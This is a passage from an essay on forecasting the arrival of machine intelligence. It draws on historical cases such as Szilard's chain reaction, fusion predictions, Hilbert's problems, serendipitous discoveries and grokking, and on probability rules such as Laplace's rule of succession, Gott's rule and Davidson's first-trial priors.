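Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that it set him pondering as he walked the streets. When a traffic light on Southampton Row turned green and he crossed, he thought of an element that would split when it absorbed one neutron and give off two. Each of those could split another nucleus, so the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Such a chain reaction avoids the waste that Rutherford had described because it supplies its own projectiles.

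The historian Richard Rhodes dates the idea to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech. Szilard himself dated it only to "about the time" of the meeting.

Stuart Russell relied on Rhodes's date in November 2014, when he replied to an essay on AI. The essay, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), had argued that accelerating progress does not show that a goal is near if nobody knows what the goal is or what stands in the way. Another commentator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had suggested that the wait might be centuries. Russell answered that the insight that makes something possible sometimes comes only hours after an authority has called it impossible. He added that the story did not prove AI would be a catastrophe, but that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility was enough.

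His claim is fair as he worded it, but he counts the hours from the speech to the idea. Szilard did not yet know which element would do what he wanted, or what experiments would find one. He first suspected beryllium, because of a mistake in the published mass of helium. He told the physicist Patrick Blackett that they should get a large block of it, and Blackett replied that Szilard would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and thought of testing all 92 elements one by one, but none of the physicists he approached was enthusiastic.

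On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later his friend Eugene Wigner told him that Otto Hahn in Berlin had found that uranium atoms split in two when they absorb a neutron. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hahn had not been looking for this, and Enrico Fermi might have found it years earlier if he had once left off the thin sheet he used to cover his uranium. By the end of January Szilard had telegraphed the Admiralty asking it to keep the patent.

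Szilard's letter is better evidence than Rutherford's speech. Rutherford had good reason to dismiss the method he was discussing. Szilard wanted a chain reaction, had understood before anyone else how it would work, and had spent five years looking for a way to produce one. He stopped in the same month that Hahn made the discovery Szilard needed.

Fermi's part in the story has also changed in the retelling. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions, then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi said that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it, and Fermi reconsidered.

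Szilard told the story himself and was present for the second half of it. He had asked Rabi to tell Fermi that splitting uranium probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that they should keep it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" The 10% was Fermi's estimate of the chance that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits and that someone could then make a chain reaction. The figure is therefore genuine, at least as Szilard remembered it, but he does not report that Fermi changed his mind. He says they went on disagreeing. Both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, while to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

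Fermi's 10% was his estimate that a nuclear chain reaction would work at all, with no date attached. About a month later, in March 1939, he and Szilard separately detected the neutrons released by fission that a chain reaction would need. Yudkowsky lists Fermi among the inventors who misjudged their own inventions. That may be right, since Szilard had looked at the same discovery and thought fission very likely released neutrons, but one outcome can't show that 10% was the wrong estimate.

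Other physicists gave opinions that were closer to forecasts of a date. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 nuclear physicists thought the uses of fission were too distant to examine carefully, and expected that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. The first bomb was tested six years later. Szilard, who was much more worried than they were, helped Einstein warn President Roosevelt in August 1939, but as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, he could not have added that the test was six years away.

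The first self-sustaining chain reaction took place at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years and three months after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. Fermi directed the work, and his team included Anderson, who later wrote about it. The first nuclear power stations did not open until the mid-1950s, so an investor who took Rutherford's advice in 1933 and stayed out of atomic power would have missed nothing for twenty years.

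### Technologies that people announced too early

Optimists had been making wrong predictions about atomic energy for thirty years before Rutherford made his speech, and his remark was partly a reply to them. Badash and colleagues collected their statements. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light our bicycles. In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the Earth. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that after Cockcroft and Walton's experiment, the British newspaper Reynolds's announced, supposedly on Rutherford's authority, that the "limitless energy" from splitting the atom might transform civilisation.

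Fusion power has been late for much longer. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston told the British Association that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. He gave no date, but later physicists did. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who presided over the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then the head of Britain's atomic research centre, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from gas heated until its nuclei fused. Within months his staff found that instabilities in the gas had produced the neutrons.

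In 1980 the US Congress passed a law setting a goal of building a demonstration fusion plant by about 2000, but never funded one. In December 2022 a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put into it, but much less than the lasers drew from the grid. As of 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, the large international reactor in France, is not scheduled to begin research until 2034.

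These forecasters knew their subject as well as Wilbur Wright knew his, and some had just built the atomic bomb. They assumed that a hydrogen bomb would be a simple upgrade, but as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes, they struggled with the technical problems of fusion for years after they had mastered fission. People close to the work can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

Some forecasts about flight also expected progress too soon. Around the end of 1905, three French enthusiasts predicted that aviators in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, written on New Year's Day 1908, Wright noted that this had not happened. He still held that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Ten months later, he told the Aéro-Club that he had given up predicting.

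Wilbur Wright's five-year forecast is hard to score. Twelve days after his letter, Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris, but he stayed up for less than two minutes, and the Wrights had managed half an hour in 1905. That summer Wilbur flew in France for everyone to see, so nobody could solve the problem independently after that. But he was much closer than the French, and he was right that it would take a long time.

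Cautious forecasts about the atom were often right as well. In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay said that radium was too scarce to justify high hopes, but that if someone found a catalyst to speed up the decay of ordinary elements, the whole future of humanity would change. He was right about radium, and he described the kind of discovery that would make his caution out of date. In 1914 Rutherford said that controlling radioactive decay to make bombs, as in a recent novel by H. G. Wells, did not "at present seem at all promising". Nobody produced a chain reaction for another 28 years.

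Suppose a sceptic had announced every January from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would produce a nuclear chain reaction in the next ten years. He would have been right the first 30 times and wrong the last 10, a score of 75%, while an optimist who announced the opposite would have scored 25%. Neither needed to know any physics. The sceptic's score depends only on how long the wait was, and he was bound to be wrong in each of the last ten years, when it mattered. People who quote Rutherford's scepticism in 1933 are quoting from those ten years, and he would look sensible if they quoted him in 1914 instead.

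### Hilbert's three problems

Experts can also misjudge which of several problems is closest to a solution. Carl Ludwig Siegel later recalled attending a lecture around 1920 in which the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three famous problems by how soon he expected someone to solve them. One was to show that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

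| Problem | When Hilbert expected a proof | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | In his own lifetime | Hilbert died in 1943, and nobody has proved it yet |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | In the lifetime of the youngest people present | Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 |
| 2 to the power √2 is transcendental | Not in the lifetime of anyone present | Rodion Kuzmin proved it in 1930 |

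Hilbert had the order exactly backwards. He was too optimistic about the first problem and far too pessimistic about the third, so general optimism or pessimism can't explain his mistakes. He knew the problems better than almost anyone, but how hard a problem looked to him was a poor guide to how soon someone would solve it. Forecasters could make the same mistake by expecting a long wait for machine intelligence because the problem seems hard, as Aaronson did in 2009, or a short wait because the remaining problems look easy.

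But three problems are a small sample, and people retell the story because Hilbert got the order backwards. Siegel might not have told it if Hilbert had been right.

### How often do experts miss what is about to happen?

Nearly every case in this argument is remembered because the forecast was wrong. People remember Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark that flight was fifty years away because he flew two years later. Many others must have said that year that something was fifty years away and been right, but nobody collects their remarks. Pessimists Archive collects pessimistic predictions, and it includes the 1903 editorial because that prediction failed.

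Suppose that over the past two centuries experts said 1,000 different inventions were not coming soon. If they were wrong 1% of the time, history would contain ten stories like Wilbur's, and if they were wrong a third of the time, it would contain more than 300. A writer could find two good stories in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of which rate is correct. A list of late technologies has the same problem. Fusion is famous because it is so late, so we can't use it to estimate how often optimists are wrong.

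The stories also become more dramatic with retelling, usually because the gap between dismissal and success gets shorter. Today in Science History quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough, who recalled a Cambridge geology professor dismissing continental drift as "sheer moonshine". Attenborough said that drift was confirmed within five years of his leaving the university. He left in 1947, but most geologists did not accept drift until the 1960s. Ending the nuclear story at the traffic light similarly makes nine years of work look like a single night.

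The cases do refute the claim that the people closest to a breakthrough always know when it is near. Wright and Szilard were as close as anyone could be. That is enough for Russell, who needed only to show that the chance of an early breakthrough is not negligible just because an authority calls it impossible.

The cases of Wright and Szilard show that people sometimes overlook a nearby breakthrough, but not how often, so they are not enough for a forecast. The result of the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule depended on whether people overlook a nearby breakthrough one time in ten or seven times in ten, and the two cases are consistent with either rate. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, a historian would have to gather forecasts without knowing how they turned out, including the dull ones, and count how often people missed a breakthrough that was near.

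## How much do technical breakthroughs depend on chance?

People sometimes fail to see a breakthrough coming because nobody is looking for it. Hahn, for example, was not trying to split the uranium atom. Even if machine intelligence needs a discovery like Hahn's, forecasting it may still be useful, because a discovery can be accidental in several ways, and somebody else would soon have made some of these accidental discoveries.

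A discovery is *serendipitous* if it is valuable and the discoverer either was not looking for it or reached it by an unplanned route. Horace Walpole coined the word *serendipity* in 1754, taking it from a tale about three princes of Serendip who kept finding things they were not looking for.

### Aimed and unaimed searches

The sociologist Robert Merton collected stories of serendipity for decades. Yaqub started from Merton's archive and gathered 118 examples for the working paper *Serendipity* (2016; published in *Research Policy* in 2018). He sorted them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and by which problem the discovery solved, and named each type after a writer on serendipity.

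| Type | The search | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a problem | A different problem | Investigators checking whether a 1943 mustard gas explosion was an enemy attack noticed that the soldiers' white blood cells had fallen, which led to chemotherapy for cancer |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a problem | The same problem, by an unplanned route | Charles Goodyear had tried for ten years to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
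| Bushian | Not aimed at any problem | A problem people already had | A dentist saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | Not aimed at any problem | A problem nobody had posed yet | Hans Christian Oersted noticed in 1820 that an electric current moved a compass needle, and others later built the telegraph |

The type of serendipity can depend on how far back the historian looks. Yaqub points out that Goodyear seems to have had no plan to a historian who looks only at the moment when the rubber touched the stove, but he had worked ceaselessly on the problem for the previous ten years.

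Yaqub classes the discovery of X-rays as Bushian. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating and tinkering with another physicist's experiments on electrical discharges when he noticed a mysterious glow. He wasn't trying to help doctors, but his discovery let them see inside the body without cutting it open, which they had long wanted to do.

Penicillin is harder to classify. In 1928 Alexander Fleming returned from a holiday and found that a mould had contaminated a plate of bacteria and killed those near it. If he was looking for substances that kill bacteria, he found one by an unplanned route, but if he was only studying how the bacteria grew, he solved a problem he wasn't working on. Yaqub thinks an earlier accident made him alert to the mould. A drop from his runny nose had fallen on a plate and dissolved some of the bacteria.

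Fleming's mould became a usable drug only in the 1940s, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it with help from Merck and Pfizer. They had some luck too. A laboratory aide named Mary Hunt noticed a yellow mould on a rotten cantaloupe in a fruit market, and by Yaqub's account it was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's. But by then people wanted better moulds, so someone was much more likely to notice one than in 1928.

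The chemists who discovered fission were trying to answer a specific question, whether uranium turns into radium when neutrons hit it. They found barium instead, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. A 1963 article in *Science*, which Yaqub quotes, argued that their result was certain to be important whatever it was. Luck played a much larger part in what they found than in whether it mattered. The discovery is Walpolian on Yaqub's grid for the chemists, who solved a problem they had not set themselves, but it solved the problem Szilard had been working on for years.

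We can't tell from any of this what share of breakthroughs depend on chance. Merton and Yaqub collected cases that somebody had already called serendipitous, and Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible. Merton thought that many of them were exaggerated, understated or legendary. He wrote himself reminders to check them, but seldom settled the matter to his satisfaction. Scientists also hide luck, because journals expect a tidy argument and because an accident can make a discoverer look less competent. So the true share could be higher or lower than the stories suggest.

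### Accidents in machine learning

In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, a type of neural network, to translate between languages. It worked, so the original result was not serendipitous in Yaqub's sense. Other people then used transformers to build large language models, which do far more than translate. The closest case in Yaqub's collection is minoxidil, a treatment for high blood pressure that turned out to regrow hair. To predict in 2016 when computers would hold a conversation, a forecaster would have had to guess that the relevant advance would come from machine translation.

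Even specialists did not expect the transformer to achieve so much. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Mikhail Belkin, a co-author of the *Nature* comment on human-level AI, calls it shocking that a machine can learn language just by predicting the next word. He says that until recently researchers thought this should not work.

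"Grokking" was discovered through a now-famous accident. Researchers train a neural network on one set of examples and test it on others. Sometimes the network memorises the training examples but does badly on the test, and researchers usually stop training at that point. In grokking, the network learns the general rule with further training, but only long after it has memorised the examples.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems in a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, but with 97 numbers instead of 12. It got nearly all of those right in under 1,000 training steps, but took almost a million to do as well on the other half, and showed very little sign of doing so in the first 100,000. Anyone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

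People often say that researchers discovered grokking because someone left a run on by mistake. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes a talk in which Alethea Power, who led the team, said they had been lucky, "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." A team member had gone on vacation without stopping the training. According to MIT Technology Review, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours. The main text of the paper mentions no accident, as one would expect if scientists leave luck out of their papers.

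The story is probably true. The accounts differ over who forgot and for how long, but they agree that someone left a run going by mistake, and Power was in a position to know. For the million-step result, however, Power and colleagues deliberately raised the limit on training and left out weight decay, a setting that helps networks find general rules, to emphasise how late the improvement can come.

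Burda and Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model must see before it can add any two numbers, so on Yaqub's grid their discovery is Mertonian, like Goodyear's. Their finding probably did not depend much on that one mistake. The experiments were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and other researchers had already found that some networks get worse on new examples and then improve again if training continues. By October 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could produce grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and could eliminate it on arithmetic.

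Grokking is also a small discovery compared with fission. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers had studied it only in extremely small networks by 2024, and nobody knew whether the findings would hold in large ones. For forecasters, grokking mainly shows that researchers can miss a result already within reach if they follow the standard practice of stopping when a network seems to have finished learning. The researcher Hattie Zhou asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone can ever be confident that a model has stopped learning.

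MIT Technology Review reported that many abilities of the large language model GPT-4 also surprised its makers at OpenAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, said that a language model that learns to solve mathematics problems in English and then reads some French literature can solve them in French. He added that even in hindsight it is hard to say why particular abilities appeared when they did.

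It is unclear whether such abilities count as serendipity. A company that trains a larger model hopes it will be better at almost everything, so any new ability is partly what the company was looking for. Yaqub had the same difficulty classifying the discovery of saccharin, whose discoverer had a broad brief to study sugar's properties but worked on a programme that a sugar importer had set up. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to do new things but could not say which. That is a much smaller surprise than Fleming's. It interferes less with forecasts of general progress than with forecasts of a particular ability.

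### Would somebody else have found it?

Two astronomers, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, independently predicted in the mid-1840s where to look for the planet Neptune. If either had died young, the other would still have made the prediction. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots and natural selection.

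In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) took multiple discoveries to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein were among the many people who had reached it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that in 1961 he had gone further and argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that only discoveries made once would need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so other people had to make them again.

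If Merton is right, chance determines who makes a discovery and in which year, while the accumulated knowledge and tools determine the decade. Fission fits this well. The discovery of the neutron in 1932 made it possible to find fission, Fermi's group missed it in 1934, and Hahn's group recognised it at the end of 1938. The year mattered a great deal, because if Fermi had recognised fission in 1934, governments would have known about it five years before the Second World War.

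The lists are weaker evidence than they look, partly because people can disagree about whether two discoveries are the same. Ogburn and Thomas pair Immanuel Kant's theory of how the solar system formed with Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which came 41 years later and was more detailed. They also name both Langley and the Wrights as claimants to the flying machine, although Langley's machine failed and the Wrights' flew. They acknowledged that the distinction was often hard to make. Yaqub cites Susan Cozzens, who studied how scientists settle disputes over priority and suggested that multiples may partly be a product of those disputes. Scientists decide afterwards how similar two discoveries were, and two people may share credit for work that was not really the same.

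The short gaps between many of the listed discoveries are also misleading. Once a discovery is widely known, nobody can make it again independently. So two people can appear on the list 50 years apart only if the world overlooked the earlier one, as it overlooked Gregor Mendel's work on heredity from 1865 to 1900. If nobody had discovered calculus in the 1600s, someone might have done so ten years later or a hundred, and we can't tell which from the few years between Newton and Leibniz.

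A list of multiple discoveries also does not show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose researchers are working on 1,000 problems, with enough people on each to produce an average of one solution per decade. If they succeed independently and never hear of one another's results, after a decade about 368 problems will have no solution, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. A historian could then list 264 multiple discoveries, nearly twice as many as the 1922 list contains, even though more than a third of the problems were still unsolved.

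Some discoveries also came decades after they became possible. Physicists had batteries and compasses for 20 years before Oersted noticed that a current moves a compass needle. They had used the kind of tube that led Röntgen to X-rays since the 1870s, and bacteriologists had grown bacteria on plates since the 1880s, long before Fleming noticed penicillin on one. Nobody was looking for what was eventually found. Merton's claim has two conditions, that the necessary tools have accumulated and that many people are working on the problem, and it is much more convincing when both hold.

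Both conditions seem to hold for machine intelligence, since many well-funded groups are pursuing it with similar methods and chips. If one group would take an average of 50 years to find a missing idea, the first of ten equally good groups working independently would find it in an average of five. But groups that copy one another are not independent. If they all assume that the same approach will work, an idea outside it could take a long time to find, and Yaqub warns that close-knit networks may discourage serendipity for this reason.

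### One missing insight or five

The number of missing ideas affects the date as much as the average wait does. If machine intelligence needs one more insight, and researchers have a constant chance of about 2% a year of finding it, the average wait is 50 years and the chance of success within ten years is about 18%. If it needs five insights that researchers must find one after another, with an average wait of ten years for each, the average total is still 50 years, but the chance of finding all five within ten years is only about 0.4%.

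If researchers find an average of one insight every ten years, they might still find none or several in a given decade. Under a Poisson distribution, the chances of finding exactly none, one, two, three or four are about 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4%, 6.1% and 1.5%, which leaves 0.4% for five or more. The table compares the two cases over longer periods.

| | One insight, average wait 50 years | Five in sequence, average wait 10 years each |
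|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 18% | 0.4% |
| Chance within 20 years | 33% | 5% |
| Chance within 50 years | 63% | 56% |
| Chance within 100 years | 86% | 97% |
| 80% interval | 5 to 115 years | 24 to 80 years |

Two forecasters can therefore agree that the average wait is 50 years and still differ by a factor of about 50 on the chance of arrival within the next decade. Five separate strokes of luck are unlikely to all come quickly or all come slowly, so the second column has lower chances of both very short and very long waits.

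The wait also depends on whether the insights must come one after another. If researchers could look for all five at once, with the same average wait of ten years for each, the chance of having all of them within ten years would rise to about 10%, and the average total wait would fall to 23 years. Sometimes they can't, because one discovery leads them to the question behind the next. Yaqub counts eight serendipitous steps, spanning well over a century, between the discovery that a tree bark relieves fever and the mass production of penicillin.

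Nobody knows how many insights machine intelligence still needs, and some people think it needs none. A forecaster who is unsure should work out the chance of arrival for each possible number of insights and average those chances, rather than average the number of insights first. Suppose she thinks one insight and five insights are equally likely, with an average total wait of 50 years in either case. The chance of arrival within ten years is 18% if one insight is needed and 0.4% if five are, so her overall chance is about 9%. If she instead assumes three insights, the average of one and five, and keeps the same average wait, she gets only about 2%. Her estimate falls because nearly all of her chance of an early date comes from the possibility that only one insight is missing, which assuming three leaves out.

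Chance also makes late dates more likely. If each of the five insights took exactly ten years, machine intelligence would arrive in 50 years. When each wait depends on luck, the 80% interval runs from 24 to 80 years, and if everything depends on one insight, it runs from 5 to 115. A lucky accident could bring machine intelligence within a few years, but it might also not happen this century. Luck is therefore a reason to spread probability over more years without favouring an early or late date.

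### From discovery to working technology

A forecaster who can't predict a discovery may still have time to react after it happens. The first self-sustaining chain reaction came four years after the discovery of fission, and the first bomb two and a half years after that. Penicillin took more than a decade to become a useful drug. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan estimated in 1935 that inventions took an average of 24 years to go from a first working machine or patent to a first practical use, and another 26 to reach important use. But doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery.

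The delay between a discovery and its use gives warning only to people who recognise the discovery's importance. Fleming could not have known in 1928 that his mould would become a mass-produced drug in the 1940s. Szilard recognised the importance of fission within weeks because he had been waiting for it. People who have already worked out what kind of discovery would bring machine intelligence closer will get more warning than others.

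Software might shorten the delay, because people can copy a better program in seconds, without a factory, and run it immediately on any suitable computer. Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI describes a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times quicker, and better algorithms made it another 43,000 times quicker.

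Muehlhauser also mentions a method for checking proofs that became 10²⁰ times more efficient through a single breakthrough. A method that can become so much faster was probably too slow for anyone to use before, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems that software can change suddenly. The first large improvements to such a method may have no practical effect, and people who follow the field can notice them before the method becomes useful.

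Large AI systems also need chips, data and money, which take time to acquire. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, five years after the transformer was introduced. That is longer than the gap between the discovery of fission and the first chain reaction. An insight that required a new kind of chip or a much larger data centre could take years to have an effect. One that worked on existing machines might take weeks, and outsiders might get no warning if the company that found it kept it secret.

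Unplanned abilities are different because the system already exists when people discover what it can do. Lauro Langosco, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that nobody would know GPT-5's capabilities until it had been trained and tested. Any warning must therefore come from tests before release or from studying what happens inside the network during training. Neel Nanda told Quanta Magazine that "it's possible for things that seem sudden to actually be gradual under the surface." When he analyzed a small network that had grokked, he found that it had been building the general solution gradually while its test scores were still poor.

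## Can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

A forecaster needs a rate of discovery to work out the chance of finding a missing insight within ten years. The examples so far have assumed one. People usually get such rates by counting past events. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because many burned down last year. For machine intelligence, dividing zero successes by 70 years of trying gives a rate of zero, but the same calculation would have ruled out powered flight in 1902, a year before the first flight.

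Some people conclude that no number for such an event means anything. Others have looked for a better way to use the zero.

### What 70 years without success imply

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, according to someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under his *rule of succession*, the probability of another sunrise after *N* sunrises in *N* days is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three sunrises, the probability of a fourth is therefore 80%.

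The rule works for failures too. Suppose a computer picks *p* at random between 0 and 1, then picks another random number for each year, and a year succeeds if its number is lower than *p*. Every year then has a chance *p* of success. If the first *n* years all fail, *p* is the lowest of the *n* + 1 numbers so far. One of the next *m* years will succeed if the lowest of all *n* + *m* + 1 numbers is among the *m* new ones. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of success in the next *m* years is

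*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, 70 years before 2026. The chance of success in the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%, and in the next 50 years it is 50/121, or about 41%.

Both figures assume that nobody has yet built AGI. Chen and colleagues, who argue that language models are already generally intelligent, would reject that assumption, so the calculation is of no use to them. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Someone who uses that definition can still reasonably accept the assumption. But the rule counts every year without AGI as the same kind of failure, whether it is 1957 or a year that ends with a system "almost" there.

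Davidson applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then argued against trusting this result, because before any research has started the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten years, which would have been an unreasonable forecast in 1956. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, from 83% if each trial lasts two years to 99% if each lasts a month.

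By now the length of a trial hardly matters. The chance for the next ten years is 12.5% with monthly trials and 11% with ten-year trials. The starting date matters much more. Davidson considered counting from 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as he thinks the brain has. That leaves only 26 failures and raises the chance for the next ten years to 27%.

### Between five and five hundred years

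Laplace made every value of *p* equally likely so as not to favour any. But he could have chosen to be neutral about other quantities instead, and treating every value of one quantity as equally likely means favouring some values of the others.

John McCarthy, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop and gave AI its name, wrote in an essay on the history of the field that human-level intelligence would take between five and five hundred years, and that nobody could be more precise. He thought it clearly needed one major stroke of genius, and possibly more. The rest might then take only a few years, or it might require many further discoveries, one after another. He added that he did not mean to deny that the field had advanced.

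Suppose someone is certain that the answer lies within McCarthy's range and wants to treat everything in it alike. She could spread her probability evenly over the years, or over orders of magnitude, so that 5 to 50 years gets as much as 50 to 500. She could also spread it evenly over the speed of progress, meaning the share of the total work researchers finish each year, which runs from a fifth to a five-hundredth.

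| Spread evenly over | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 9% | 252 years |
| Orders of magnitude | 15% | 50% | 50 years |
| Speed of progress | 51% | 91% | 10 years |

The chance of arrival within ten years rises from 1% to 51% across the rows, although she has learned nothing new. An even spread over years puts 91% of the probability on waits of more than 50 years, so it is a confident forecast of a late date, even though it looks the most neutral. An even spread over speeds is a confident forecast of an early date.

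The even spread over orders of magnitude seems closest to what people mean when they say they have no idea how long something will take. It gives the span from 5 to 10 years the same probability as the span from 250 to 500. Aaronson was thinking this way when he said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent". According to a historical study by Open Philanthropy, the mathematician I. J. Good was too in 1959, when he guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1½", or about 13 to 30 years. But this spread is still a choice, and anyone who uses it should be able to justify it.

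Any wide interval hides the same choice. In his 2016 study, Muehlhauser gave a 70% chance that machine intelligence would arrive in 10 to 120 years, and called the estimate unstable. Spreading that 70% evenly over years gives about a 13% chance of arrival between 2026 and 2046, while spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude of the wait gives about 31%.

### Gott's rule and the six dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought he could avoid such choices by using only the age of the thing in question. The idea came to him at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. If he was seeing it at a random moment in its life, there was a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of that life had passed. The Wall would then last for between a third and three times its present age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves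 retells the story in his first critique of the rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

In *Nature* in 1993, Gott used a 95% interval instead. There is a 95% probability that an observer sees a thing during the middle 95% of its life, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. The search for machine intelligence is 70 years old, so by this rule it has between 1.8 and 2,730 years to go.

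Gott's rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) that something *n* years old will end within the next *m* years. For machine intelligence, it gives 12.5% for the next ten years and about 42% for the next 50. The rule is Laplace's formula without the 1, which is what Laplace's formula approaches as the trials get shorter, so the agreement between the two does not independently support either figure.

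Caves (2008) showed that Gott's argument fails once you know a thing's age. If you pick things without regard to their age, half of them will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't help you predict how long one thing of known age will last. For that, you should start with what you already believed about how long such things last, rule out the lifetimes shorter than its current age, and keep the relative chances of the rest. Gott's rule leaves out those prior beliefs, so it gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of living to 120.

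In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 if his rule was right. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008.

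Waiting for a baseball title is more like waiting for machine intelligence, because both end in a success. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott gave a 95% probability that their next win would come between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule gave a 10% chance of a win that soon. Caves got 26% just by assuming that each of the 30 clubs was equally likely to win each year.

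Caves showed that the rule follows from one particular prior, in which the probability of a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², and that this prior makes sense only for someone who can identify no relevant time scale. He thought such time scales were easy to find for most human institutions and creations. For AI, one could start with how long researchers have taken to reach other ambitious goals. A forecaster who considers this has little reason to take 2,730 years seriously.

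Gott also assumes that people ask the question at random moments. But if the number of people wondering about machine intelligence doubles every ten years until it arrives, about half of all those who ever wonder will do so in the last ten years. A typical person who asks would then be much closer to its arrival than Gott's rule implies.

### A first year with one chance in 300

Davidson kept Laplace's method but put back some of the information that Laplace left out. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears each year how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI yet. He then asked what probability she should give to AGI arriving in the years ahead.

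Her answer depends mostly on the *first-trial probability*, the chance she gave to success in the very first year. Suppose it was 1/*N*. A simple way to see what follows is to pretend that she had already watched *N* imaginary years, one of which succeeded. After *n* real years of failure she has seen one success in *N* + *n* years, so she gives the next year a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *m* years and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of success:

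*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred 300. After 70 years of failure, raising *N* from 2 to 300 lowers the chance of success in the next ten years from 12% to about 2.6% (10/379), and in the next 50 years from 41% to about 12%. The ten-year chance is 5.6% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and 0.9% if it is 1/1,000.

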